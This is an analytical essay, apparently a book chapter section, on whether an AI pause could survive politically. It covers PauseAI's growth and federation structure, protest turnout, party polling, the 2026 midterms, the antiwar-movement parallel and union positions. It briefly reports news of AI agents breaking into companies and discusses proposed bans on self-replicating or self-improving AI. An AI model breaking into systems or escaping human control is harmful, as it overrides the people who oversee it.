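Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue isn't yet extremely important to them, according to *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026). A voter who supports a pause but cares more about rent and health care is unlikely to notice if a congressional committee cuts the budget for inspectors.

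The groups' sign-up lists grew suddenly in September 2026, after news broke that AI agents had broken into companies and Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Signing up could mean anything from joining a mailing list to volunteering.

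Other lists are hard to compare with this one. In an older count, PauseAI had more than 2,000 members on its Discord chat server and more than 100 volunteers. A commenter on the mid-2026 appeal by da Rui and Fournes recalled that ControlAI had about 100,000 newsletter subscribers. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, is collecting names for a global slowdown through Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition advertised as having the backing of online creators with more than 300 million subscribers. Most of those subscribers probably haven't signed the petition.

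Turnout is a better test because people have to give up an afternoon to attend. PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023, drew two people, including Joseph Miller, now its director. About 300 joined the February 2026 march in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that PauseAI's largest rally so far, on November 21, drew around 1,000 people, but doesn't say who counted them.

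In the United States, Stop the AI Race joined a national walkout across 50 cities and campuses on October 20. The organizer was Irreplaceable, a group founded in August by climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and unions. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported a crowd of about two dozen outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, where an organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke. If every site had drawn that many, the national total would have been about 1,200. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organizations, including a large nurses' union, so the partners were evidently much more willing to endorse the walkout than to get their members to attend.

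| Date | Event | Turnout | What the organizers asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First PauseAI UK protest, London | 2 | A pause |
| February 2026 | March by PauseAI UK and Pull The Plug, London | About 300 | A pause |
| October 20, 2026 | Walkout at OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen | A freeze, and laws from Congress |
| November 21, 2026 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 | A pause |
| December 5, 2026 | March Against The Machines, London | Hundreds | Democratic oversight and regulation |

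Many of these people don't belong to a pause group. PauseAI UK and Pull The Plug brought about equal numbers to the February march, so PauseAI UK brought about 150 people. According to its *About Us*, Pull The Plug wants binding citizens' assemblies to decide what role AI should play. It organized the December march with Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement, and the invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, didn't mention a pause.

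Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who joined the February march out of concern about AI's present harms agreed on the demand for a pause "of their own accord" at an assembly afterward. A commenter who was there disagreed, saying that each table had listed its members' worries, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organizers had settled on the demand before the march began. If so, much of the crowd was marching for a demand that others had chosen.

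Few of the people who signed up during the September surge came to the November rally. "Tens of thousands" of new supporters means at least 20,000, so at most one in twenty came, even if everyone at the rally had signed up in September. This is partly because many of them must live far away.

PauseAI UK had estimated in the spring that attendance at its protests doubled about every seven months. On that trend, 300 marchers in February would have become a little over 700 by late November without any surge, so the new names may have added only about 300 people to the rally. The comparison is rough because the two crowds had different organizers. In the chapter's most hopeful scenario, a million people march on Westminster after an AI disaster. Without a disaster, a crowd of 1,000 that doubled every seven months would take almost six years to reach a million.

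Organizers are even scarcer. PauseAI's older figures imply one volunteer for every twenty people on its Discord server. By mid-2026, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, or 2,400 a year. PauseCon, the federation's training conference, brought about 80 people to Brussels in February 2026. Two conferences of that size a year would train one person for every fifteen who applied. Chapters also train people, but da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that newcomers arrive faster than the federation as a whole can take them in.

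Very few people pay regular dues. PauseAI France, the strongest chapter, has a little over a hundred paying members. PauseAI couldn't count how many people took part in its campaigns until early 2026, when it introduced Activoice, a tool that lets someone send a personalized email to a representative in under a minute.

### Mobilizing and organizing

An email campaign and a training conference build different kinds of strength. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han calls these approaches mobilizing and organizing. A group that mobilizes makes each action quick and easy to get as many people as possible to act. A group that organizes teaches some of those people to recruit and lead others, which takes much longer and requires giving them real responsibility.

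Han studied local chapters of two national American associations, one working on the environment and the other on health care. She used observation, surveys and field experiments to compare chapters that had a strong record of getting people involved with similar chapters that had a weak one. In the weak chapters, a few dedicated people, whom Han called lone wolves, tended to do most of the work themselves. The most active chapters both mobilized, by asking large numbers of people to take easy actions, and organized, by training some of them to take on harder ones.

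This kind of comparison can't fully rule out that the strong chapters started with better volunteers, although the field experiments help. Han also measured how active people were, not whether a group could keep a law in force. But her findings fit the work members would have to do after winning a pause. Someone who has sent one email can send another after reading a newsletter, but explaining to a legislator's staff why an exemption is too broad takes practice, and it helps if the staff have met the person before.

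PauseAI Australia has partly made this change. One of its founders spent about six hours on her first email to a politician. She went to her first meeting with almost no support, and a staff member there told her that no constituent had ever raised AI. New volunteers now get sample emails, and an experienced colleague can join them at their first meeting.

The number of organizers can also multiply. If ten organizers each trained one new organizer a year, the new ones did the same, and nobody left, there would be 80 after three years. If half of them left each year, there would still be ten. A chapter therefore has to keep organizers as well as train them if it is to grow, and winning a pause would test how many stay.

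### How PauseAI's federation works

PauseAI is a federation of self-governing chapters bound by a shared charter. By mid-2026 it had more than fifteen national groups, most of which began with one person. An older PauseAI guide, *national groups*, told founders to describe their plan on the Discord server and then contact the global team for funding, materials and an official email address.

PauseAI has since adopted a charter that distinguishes local groups from chapters. A local group is an informal gathering in a city or country. It needs approval from the national chapter's lead or the global organizing director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. To become a chapter, a group must show that it can run sustained campaigns and maintain a core team. Chapters get more support and take on more responsibility.

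The German chapter starts local groups in a fairly standard way. Once a local leader comes forward, a full-time volunteer from the national chapter plans a first event with them, travels to the city and helps them hand out flyers. The new group then joins a monthly call with the others, and the national chapter tracks its progress and tries to make sure the group could continue if its leader left.

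Every chapter adopts PauseAI's core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. It can add to these but can't contradict them. The global team enforces this through a brand license, a revocable right to use PauseAI's name. In mid-2026 the team was also taking ownership of the chapters' web domains and social media accounts so that it could withdraw those too, but it hadn't finished. Each member signs the code of conduct, and local groups pass important press requests to the national or global level.

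Volunteers learn mostly from other volunteers. Da Rui and Fournes call this recursive organizing, because each organizer trains people who then train others. The conferences speed this up. Within weeks of the Brussels meeting, attendees founded PauseAI Belgium, started a group of lawyers exploring lawsuits over government negligence on AI risk, and ran Czechia's largest AI safety events that year. The lawyers could be especially useful in the court fights that would follow winning a pause.

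Until late 2025, a leadership team of about twenty people shaped PauseAI's direction, with different members attending each meeting. A small paid executive team under Maxime Fournes now runs the organization and answers to a board that includes the founder, Joep Meindertsma. Senior volunteers and chapter leads can give advice through a council. Chapters still decide most of their local activities.

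This arrangement lets PauseAI respond quickly to news, but winning a pause could strain it. Suppose a regulator published rules that the executive team judged good enough to end the pause, but the German chapter disagreed. The team could revoke the chapter's license. The chapter could then change its name and keep most of its volunteers, because they are probably loyal to the people they work with.

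### The British chapter

PauseAI UK operates on little money. Miller ran it largely alone until about 2025, but it now has a deputy director, several committed volunteers who have taken on large parts of the work, and local groups in a growing number of cities. These groups give a standard talk on AI risk, lobby their members of Parliament and bring people to protests. On the chapter's online platform, volunteers can pick tasks that suit their skills and location, or start their own projects.

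PauseAI's central organization has given chapters seed funding and small grants, and its older records show more than €40,000 in such grants. When its support for PauseAI UK was about to run out in mid-2026, an appeal to individual donors soon raised about £5,000, enough to cover less than three weeks of the chapter's £100,000 annual budget. Gates warns that groups kept short of money can develop a scarcity mindset and fail to act when they could achieve a lot.

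Dues could cover the budget. At £10 a month, the chapter would need about 830 paying members, roughly eight times as many as PauseAI France has. That would be about 4% of 20,000 new supporters, which is difficult but not unrealistic. Dues would also depend less on any one person than a single large grant does, because the chapter would lose only £120 a year if a member left. But many might cancel once a pause became law, unless the chapter had already persuaded them that the work would continue.

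The chapter has sketched two ways it might win. One is a march of a million people. The other is a permanent lobby of 10,000 dedicated volunteers, with 20 in each constituency who write to their member of Parliament and go to meetings together. With 650 constituencies, this would take 13,000 people. The chapter's model for the lobby is the American sugar lobby, whose supporters once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks.

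A permanent lobby would be much better suited to defending a pause. The sugar lobby, for example, has protected its policies for decades, but sugar growers and their suppliers earn a living from those policies. Pause volunteers would gain only what everyone else gained, so they would have less reason to keep calling lawmakers once other people seemed to be defending the pause.

### What would keep members after a win

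Fear of a near threat brings many people in, as the September surge showed. In its theory of growth, PauseAI UK assumes that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before they worry about superhuman AI, and that more people reach that point as AI improves. The chapter therefore expects most of its new members to join because of AI progress. A pause that worked would stop alarming new models from appearing, and people who had joined because of the news might then leave.

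Da Rui and Fournes say that a movement needs one clear demand and can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies. "Pause AI" is a very clear demand, but after a win the work would largely be about details, such as how many inspectors the regulator employs and which medical projects may exceed the training limit. If the win were an American law, members outside the United States would lose less of their purpose, because PauseAI's European and Australian chapters could go on campaigning for a treaty.

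Friendships between members would survive a pause more easily. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Nearly all the applicants already believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their earlier experience of activism. Some PauseAI volunteers fit this pattern. One software developer went to the Brussels conference, met people who shared his worries in person for the first time, and quit his job to volunteer full-time. But friends can keep meeting for years even if their group has nothing useful to do.

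Some members have other reasons to stay. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much more about other AI risks or grievances than about extinction. Because most pause proposals would leave existing chatbots in use, complaints about jobs, fakes and data centers would continue. These members might stay active but not care much whether the pause held.

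Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes Firebell, a group that would depend even more on alarm. People would join by endorsing a statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency, and their main task would be to spread the word and recruit more members. This could work very well before a pause, but afterward members would have to keep calling AI an emergency while the law appeared to be working. Grace also suggests that members ring bells outside a laboratory when it takes a dangerous step. That would adapt easily to a pause, since they could do the same when a company broke the law.

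PauseAI UK has already done something close to monitoring. In August 2025 it published a letter, signed by more than 60 politicians, criticizing Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may not have caused this, but the campaign shows that a small chapter can find a broken promise and get politicians to object. The chapter has also submitted written evidence on a cybersecurity bill and proposed amendments to it, which is the kind of slow legislative work that would follow a pause.

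Ordinary members could help with much of this. They could question candidates about renewal, comment on draft rules and visit the legislators who set the regulator's budget. If 15 members of Congress effectively controlled that budget, 20 reliable volunteers in each of their districts would total 300 people, the size of the London march. But the volunteers would have to live in those districts and come back every year. PauseAI US is closer to having such a network than the rest of the movement. In mid-2026, one of its employees said its top priority was getting volunteers across the country to meet with congressional offices in their home districts.

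### Where the federation is weak

Some chapters have depended on one or two people, and da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that groups sometimes ended when a main volunteer moved away or got busy. If each of two leaders has a 30% chance of leaving in any year and nobody replaces them, the chance that both remain after five years is 3%, and the chance that at least one remains is 31%. A pause could easily last that long, so chapters would need to train successors well before their founders tired of the work.

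The split with PauseAI US leaves PauseAI's federation with no organized presence in the United States, where a pause is most likely to need defending. In February 2026, PauseAI's website still listed Holly Elmore of PauseAI US among the heads of its national chapters. By the summer, da Rui and Fournes were calling PauseAI US a distinct entity with different leaders and a different approach. The two now cooperate only informally. The federation has no organized presence in Asia either. If Congress passed a pause, the federation's volunteers could press their own governments to support it, but they couldn't visit an American legislator as constituents.

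When readers of the appeal asked why the organizations were separate, a colleague left the answer to Fournes, who was on leave. The organizations disagree partly about tone. Elmore's staff defend the confrontational style that has divided donors, while PauseAI tries to sound mainstream and measured. But outsiders see one name, so each organization's conduct affects the other's reputation, and PauseAI has no practical way to discipline a group it doesn't control.

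PauseAI also recruits through open online spaces, where it can't reliably check who people are before they join. A member might advocate violence, or work for a company that wants to discredit the movement. Da Rui and Fournes list infiltration and sabotage among the dangers they plan for. PauseAI has moved its decision-making off Discord and promises to break publicly with anyone who advocates violence. A signed code of conduct makes it easier to expel people but does little to identify them beforehand. The problem would get worse after a pause, because companies would have more to gain from infiltrating the groups that watched them. An employee with evidence of an illegal training run would need a much safer place to report it than a chat server with thousands of members.

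PauseAI responds to these worries by arguing that structure built early lasts. Da Rui and Fournes contrast their federation with Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement, which they say was united by dissent but had no clear demand. They argue that a movement lasts when people have real responsibility and ties to one another. A commenter objected that a US executive ban on Anthropic's Fable model had happened without any public campaign. Fournes answered that when an administration acts overnight without organized public support, another can undo its action just as quickly.

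Fournes's answer explains persuasively why a pause would need lasting public support, but it doesn't show that PauseAI can provide it. The federation's charter dates only from the change of leadership in December 2025. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that they can't yet trace the new structure's effect, and that chapters had planned most of the movement's visible successes of early 2026 before that change.

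## Support across the two parties, and what happens when one party owns the pause

Lasting public support would also have to survive changes of government. A ten-year pause in the United States would span five congressional elections and two or three presidential ones. If only one party wanted the pause, any of these elections could put opponents of the pause in power. In late 2026, most voters in both parties were worried about AI, but the bill to pause it came from the left wing of one party.

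### What voters in each party think

The most useful recent poll is by AP-NORC, a research center that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. Its pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. As Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Two other polls asked about safety. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September survey of 1,007 likely voters, the question was "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", and people could choose safety, innovation or "not sure". The AI Policy Institute, a Washington research group, asked about a government "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before their wide release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

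| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Supports government review before release | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Puts safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 points |

The parties differ most on speed, the question closest to a pause. Hardly anyone objects to safety in the abstract, so the bottom row probably overstates how much the parties agree about what the government should do.

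None of these questions describes a law that stops training. Over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence in a survey covered by Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. But when the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) compared several approaches in June, a majority of likely voters preferred rules for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules. A pause that ends in a system of approvals would probably be easier to defend than a permanent ban, and the Sanders–Casar bill contains both.

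Transformer, a publication on AI politics, ran a poll about the 2028 presidential race under the headline "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". The same series includes *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, an essay by Trahan (2026), a Democratic representative from Massachusetts. The poll's headline describes voters as a whole, but a pause would need support within each party.

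Opponents of a pause would talk mostly about China. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid development, though most of them also preferred caution. The poll is a year old, and when it was taken, nobody had yet spent a campaign season telling those voters that a particular law was helping China.

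How much voters appear to care about AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected polling figures just before the midterms. When the New York Times and Siena let people name any issue as the most important to their vote, less than 0.5% named AI or data centers, which put the subject joint 19th. The economy came first with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. Yet 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. These results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major but name only one as the most important. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #85* that even more voters cited other factors, including corruption and the cost of living.

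Hashim and his co-authors argue that a small group of intense voters can matter anyway. Gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, but people who vote solely on one of them can swing a close election. A pause would need a group like that in both parties, because most Republican voters who think AI is moving too fast will not abandon their party over it.

Neither party clearly owned the issue by the fall. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from the same month, reported a significant advantage for Democrats. The results may differ partly because AP-NORC's respondents could say they trusted neither party.

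Republican voters also had unsettled views of President Trump's AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 77% approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were not sure. Many of these voters could follow him for or against a pause if he took a strong position.

### What politicians have committed to

The Sanders–Casar bill, like Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centers, comes from the left. Other Democrats have asked for less. Roll Call reports that Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, responded to the bill by calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

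The bill with sponsors from both parties is weaker. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026 to set safety and transparency requirements for the largest developers. Trahan is now rewriting it so that the government could pause a model whose developer had failed to reduce a catastrophic risk. Evaluators would work inside the largest laboratories, and companies would have to report near misses. The pause power would apply to one company's model after something had gone wrong, not to the whole industry, although a regulator that used it often could produce something close to an industry-wide pause.

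Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would benefit (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a ban on superintelligence would forbid what he wants the country to win. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas titled his Republican counterpart to Trahan's essay *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*, which also describes winning the race rather than stopping it.

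Republicans in Congress have not been united on AI regulation. In 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. In the Senate, nearly every Republican joined a 99 to 1 vote to remove the ban. But those senators were protecting their states' right to regulate AI, and far fewer of them would vote for a federal halt.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

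Activists have tried harder than politicians to bring the two sides together. On September 15, 2026, FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington to press Congress to act faster on AI. Sanders spoke, followed by Steve Bannon. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes Sanders calling AI regulation "as American as apple pie".

Both men wanted tougher rules and more human control over AI, and both attacked the power of the companies' owners. The wider group of speakers agreed that safeguards should be stronger but often disagreed about which ones. FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration is broad enough for most of them to support. It calls for protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable, and someone could support all of this without supporting a pause.

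Sanders and Bannon differed most over China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. The two plans could conflict, since a treaty would need Chinese cooperation on inspections and cutting China off would make that harder to get. If a large training run in China were reported during a pause, Sanders's supporters would probably ask for talks, while Bannon's might ask for the pause to end.

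No joint organization appears to have followed. Seven weeks later, FLI's website still listed the Assembly among FLI's own projects (see Kleinman 2026, *Statement*, a response to the midterm results published there). Sanders and Bannon had shared a stage but had not set up a joint staff, a budget or a way to settle disagreements. A Republican who wants a pause would probably join Humans First, and a Democrat would probably join one of the other groups.

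### What the midterms did to support in both parties

Democrats won the House and the Senate by wide margins in November. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, by some measures the party's best result since Watergate.

The results for groups that spent money on AI safety look impressive overall but less so when split by party. Public First, which Anthropic backs, runs one political committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance mostly spent against candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Tomorrow Together is led by a former official of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign and a partner. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the main general-election races.

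| Group | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, candidates it supported | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Tomorrow Together, candidates it opposed | None | 6 of 6 lost |
| Guardrails Alliance, candidates it opposed | 1 of 1 lost | 4 of 4 lost |
| Leading the Future (industry), supported in its three main competitive races | None | 0 of 3 won |

Campaigners often say that the two groups in the middle rows went 11 for 11. Both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 wins were over ten people, nine of them Republicans. Gage points out that Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and that many of these Republicans might have lost anyway.

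Public First's record is better evidence because the same network supported candidates in both parties. If its money or its message had decided races, its Republicans should have done well too. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. The candidates' party seems to have mattered more in that race than which side of the AI fight paid for the advertisements.

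Heavy spending also failed in the most expensive contest of the year, a Democratic primary in New York in June. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, an author of New York's AI safety law whom Leading the Future had spent heavily to defeat. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted regulation.

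Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests, such as the data-center ballot measures, but that the election made strong AI laws much more likely. Both claims seem right. But the election also made a pause harder to defend among Republicans. Those who had run with the safety groups' support would have had a reason to defend it inside their own party, and four of the five Gage names lost. Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, titled his statement on the results "The pro-human movement is winning". Republicans who had just lost their seats could understandably have taken that to mean the Democrats were winning.

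### How a party's victory emptied the antiwar movement

Partisan support can collapse even when a movement's supporters have not changed their minds. The political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas studied this in the American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Their paper, *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), draws on 5,398 surveys of demonstrators at 27 protests, mostly between 2007 and 2009, along with interviews with leaders and their own observation of the movement.

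Democrats made up as much as 54% of the crowd at antiwar protests in the last two years of George W. Bush's presidency, but 19% by November 2009, ten months after Barack Obama took office, according to Reason's *Peace Nixed*. ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship* quotes a later book by Heaney and Rojas, which says the largest rallies shrank from hundreds of thousands of people to thousands and then to hundreds.

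After his election, Obama kept troops in Iraq and sent more to Afghanistan. In *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), Heaney says that activists should have been furious, but attendance at protests fell sharply and the movement lost its funding. He and Rojas argue that many Democrats had marched largely because they opposed a Republican president. Once their own party held power, they felt less threatened and turned to other issues, even though the wars continued.

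After Democrats won Congress in the 2006 elections, the movement's leaders also stopped sponsoring lobby days, even though the new majority was more likely to listen to them than the old one.

The surveys also suggest that non-Democrats left too. If a crowd of 1,000 had started with 540 Democrats and all 460 others had stayed, the Democrats' share would have fallen to 19% once about 430 of them had gone, leaving about 570 people. The real rallies shrank by far more than that, so most of the non-Democrats must have stopped coming as well. Whatever the size of the later rallies, non-Democrats' turnout, as a share of its earlier level, was about five times Democrats'. This figure is rough because the 54% starting share was a peak and the researchers did not follow the same people from one protest to the next.

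Losing Democrats probably helped drive others away from the antiwar movement. Democratic activists had linked the peace groups to unions, churches and members of Congress, and without them the broad coalitions broke up into smaller, more radical ones. Rojas wrote in *The Day Democrats Dumped the Antiwar Movement* (First Things, 2010) that the people who remained were more often independents or supporters of third parties. Smaller, angrier rallies also appeal less to people who are only mildly committed.

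One movement in one period cannot prove that party loyalty was the main cause of its decline. Violence in Iraq had also fallen by 2009, and a deep recession had given people other worries. Heaney and Rojas (2015), in *Party in the Street*, considered changes in foreign policy and concluded that the Democrats' success and dislike of Bush played a larger part. Pause advocates have reason to worry even if the other explanations are right, because antiwar activists stopped protesting while the wars continued, and pause activists would have a better reason to stop once they had won a law.

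### Three ways a pause could pass

Democrats could not pass a pause over united Republican opposition while Trump is president, because he could veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. With 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. To pass a pause without Republican votes, Democrats would therefore have to wait until at least 2029 and have a Democratic president. They would also need either 60 senators or to abolish the filibuster, which lets 41 senators block most bills. If they abolished the filibuster to pass a pause, a later Republican majority could repeal the pause just as easily.

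In this case, Democratic activists would be the ones to stop protesting. A group with 600 Democratic volunteers and 400 others would shrink to 260 if it kept a tenth of the Democrats (the antiwar movement's ratio) and half of the others. The immediate danger would be that the Democratic administration might grant too many exemptions or write lenient rules while the people it was most likely to listen to assumed the pause was in good hands. If a Republican president later tried to repeal the pause, many of these Democrats might return to defend it.

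Republican candidates would gain from promising repeal, and AI shareholders would have reason to fund their campaigns. The first test would be the November 2030 midterms. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except 1998 and 2002. A Republican House couldn't repeal the pause by itself, but it could refuse to fund the inspectors. The 2032 presidential election would matter more, because the next president would choose who ran the new department.

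Obama's health care law shows what can happen when one party passes a major law alone. Democrats passed it in 2010 without a Republican vote on the final bill, and Republicans won the House that November. The Republican repeal effort failed in the Senate by one vote in 2017. Later that year, Republicans cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero, which removed one of the law's main enforcement tools but left most of it in place. Millions of people stood to lose insurance under a full repeal. Families would have no such immediate loss to point to if a pause were repealed, because a pause would protect everyone from a danger they hoped never to see.

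A pause signed by a Republican president could come much sooner. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and would require testing and approval for the most powerful models. That bill would still fall short of a pause, but Hashim thinks Trump might sign something that would have been unthinkable a year earlier.

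If Trump signed a pause, right-wing populists would be the activists most likely to relax, because they would see it as their president's achievement. Democrats would probably stay alert. Only 4% of them approved of his handling of AI in September, and few would trust a department he had staffed. The movement might keep more of its people in this case than in the first, because most of those who distrusted the government would still want the law to work. Some of the 42% of Republicans who were unsure about his AI policy would probably come to support the pause, though they might do so only as long as he did.

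Enforcement would be the weak point of a pause signed by Trump. After years of describing AI as a race, he could sign one as part of a deal with China, then lose interest in enforcing it if the deal went badly. The companies would still gain from repeal, but a Republican who promised it would have to oppose the party's own president. Trump cannot run again, so the first test would come in the 2028 primaries, when Republican candidates decided whether to keep his policy. A pause signed in mid-2027 would have about 18 months before a new president took office.

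A pause would be hardest to repeal if large numbers in both parties had voted for it. Neither party could easily blame the other for it, and a candidate who attacked it would be attacking colleagues. But activists on both sides could decide the matter was settled, and neither party would gain much by defending the pause. AI companies would do better to avoid a public fight over repeal and ask friendly committee members for one delay or exemption at a time. Legislators in either party with military bases or large data centers in their districts would have reasons to agree.

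The 2028 election might barely test a pause like this. The yearly budget would test it sooner, since the federal fiscal year begins each October. The ban on state AI laws also shows the risk of relying on a large vote. After the Senate rejected the ban by 99 to 1, the White House tried to put it into a defense bill. When that failed too, it ordered the Justice Department to act against states with their own AI laws.

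### Are AI activists less tied to a party?

Pause advocates can reply that the antiwar movement is a poor comparison. Many of its marchers hated a particular president, whereas PauseAI's founders worried about superintelligence under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. An activist who expects AI to kill everyone has no obvious reason to worry less when Democrats gain power. Independents were the most likely to keep marching in 2009, so if the antiwar pattern holds, a movement full of such activists would keep more of its members after an election.

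This is plausible for the founders and early volunteers but less convincing for the people who joined in 2026. The founders of Irreplaceable, the group behind the October walkout, came from movements whose members mostly vote Democratic. Gage says Tomorrow Together wants to make standing up to the AI industry part of what Democrats are known for. The more such campaigns succeed, the more recruits will arrive through the party and the more the movement will resemble the one Heaney and Rojas studied.

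Independence also has a drawback, because a close tie to a party can give activists the votes in Congress that a budget fight requires. Heaney and Rojas found that the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, was much more closely tied to the Republicans than the antiwar movement was to the Democrats, while Occupy Wall Street had weaker ties to the Democrats than the antiwar movement did (Econlib, 2015). According to Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement*, the Tea Party had the most success of the three, although it never drew crowds as large as the antiwar movement's, and it became in effect a wing of its party. Pause groups would need enough Democrats and Republicans to have allies in both parties, and enough independents to keep going when either party lost interest.

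Surveys at marches could show which kind of movement this is, but nobody appears to have published the party loyalties of American pause protesters. Volunteers could ask every fifth person in a crowd which party they identified with, how strongly, and whether they would have come if a president they had voted for were in office. Surveying 50 people before an election and 50 after would be enough to clearly detect a fall from 54% to 19%, as large as the one in the antiwar movement. Detecting a fall of ten points would require surveying about 400 people each time, and American pause protests are so small that this would mean combining results from several cities.

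Many states list voters' party registration, so a group like PauseAI US could also match its own records to those lists, with its volunteers' consent, and check whether Democrats and Republicans stayed active at the same rate after an election. It could do the same for small donors.

The first chance to find out comes in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress with no pause in force. If Democratic volunteers stop visiting congressional offices that winter because they think their party will handle AI, they would probably do the same after winning a pause. If they stay, that will be encouraging but incomplete evidence, because many Democrats kept marching against the wars for two years after their party took Congress, and their share of the crowd fell mostly after the party won the White House.

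## What unions, creative workers, parents and data-center opponents want from a pause

A pause would be more likely to last if large organizations outside the two parties also fought for it. The most likely to do so are unions, creative workers, parents' groups, and people who live near proposed data centers. Some have far more members and money than any pause group, and most are already angry at the AI companies for their own reasons. But few have asked for a pause, and halting new models would do little about most of their complaints.

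### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The main formal tie between these organizations and the pause groups is a statement that FLI published on March 4, 2026. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that people from the groups involved wrote the statement at several in-person workshops, then met in New Orleans to ratify it. The statement's 33 principles cover human control of AI, concentrated power, childhood and family, personal liberty, and AI companies' legal responsibility for harm.

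One principle in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the conditional prohibition on superintelligence from FLI's 2025 statement. Two others would forbid systems that replicate or improve themselves, and would require an independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that might be hard to control. These would stop some projects, but the signers did not agree to stop training new frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. They backed something like the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill, without its temporary pause.

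The labor signers include the American Federation of Teachers (AFT); SAG-AFTRA, the union of actors and broadcasters; and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the largest US union federation. Several child-safety groups also signed, including Parents RISE! and the Heat Initiative, as did PauseAI, ControlAI and Humans First. The AFL-CIO itself, the Writers Guild and the federation of building-trades unions are not on the list.

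Signing committed these organizations to little, since a union can support 33 principles without saying which of them it would spend money on. Some signed even though the text leaves out their members' main complaint. None of the principles covers copyright or the copying of an actor's voice and face, for example. None covers data centers, electricity or water either, which may be why few of the groups fighting data centers signed.

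Weingarten, the president of the AFT, one of the signers, has since gone further. On December 1, 2026, she called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks. In *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) wants the pause to last until outsiders have verified that enforceable safeguards are in place. She also wants a ban on AI systems that improve their own abilities without human control. None of the other labor, creative or child-safety signers appears to have done the same.

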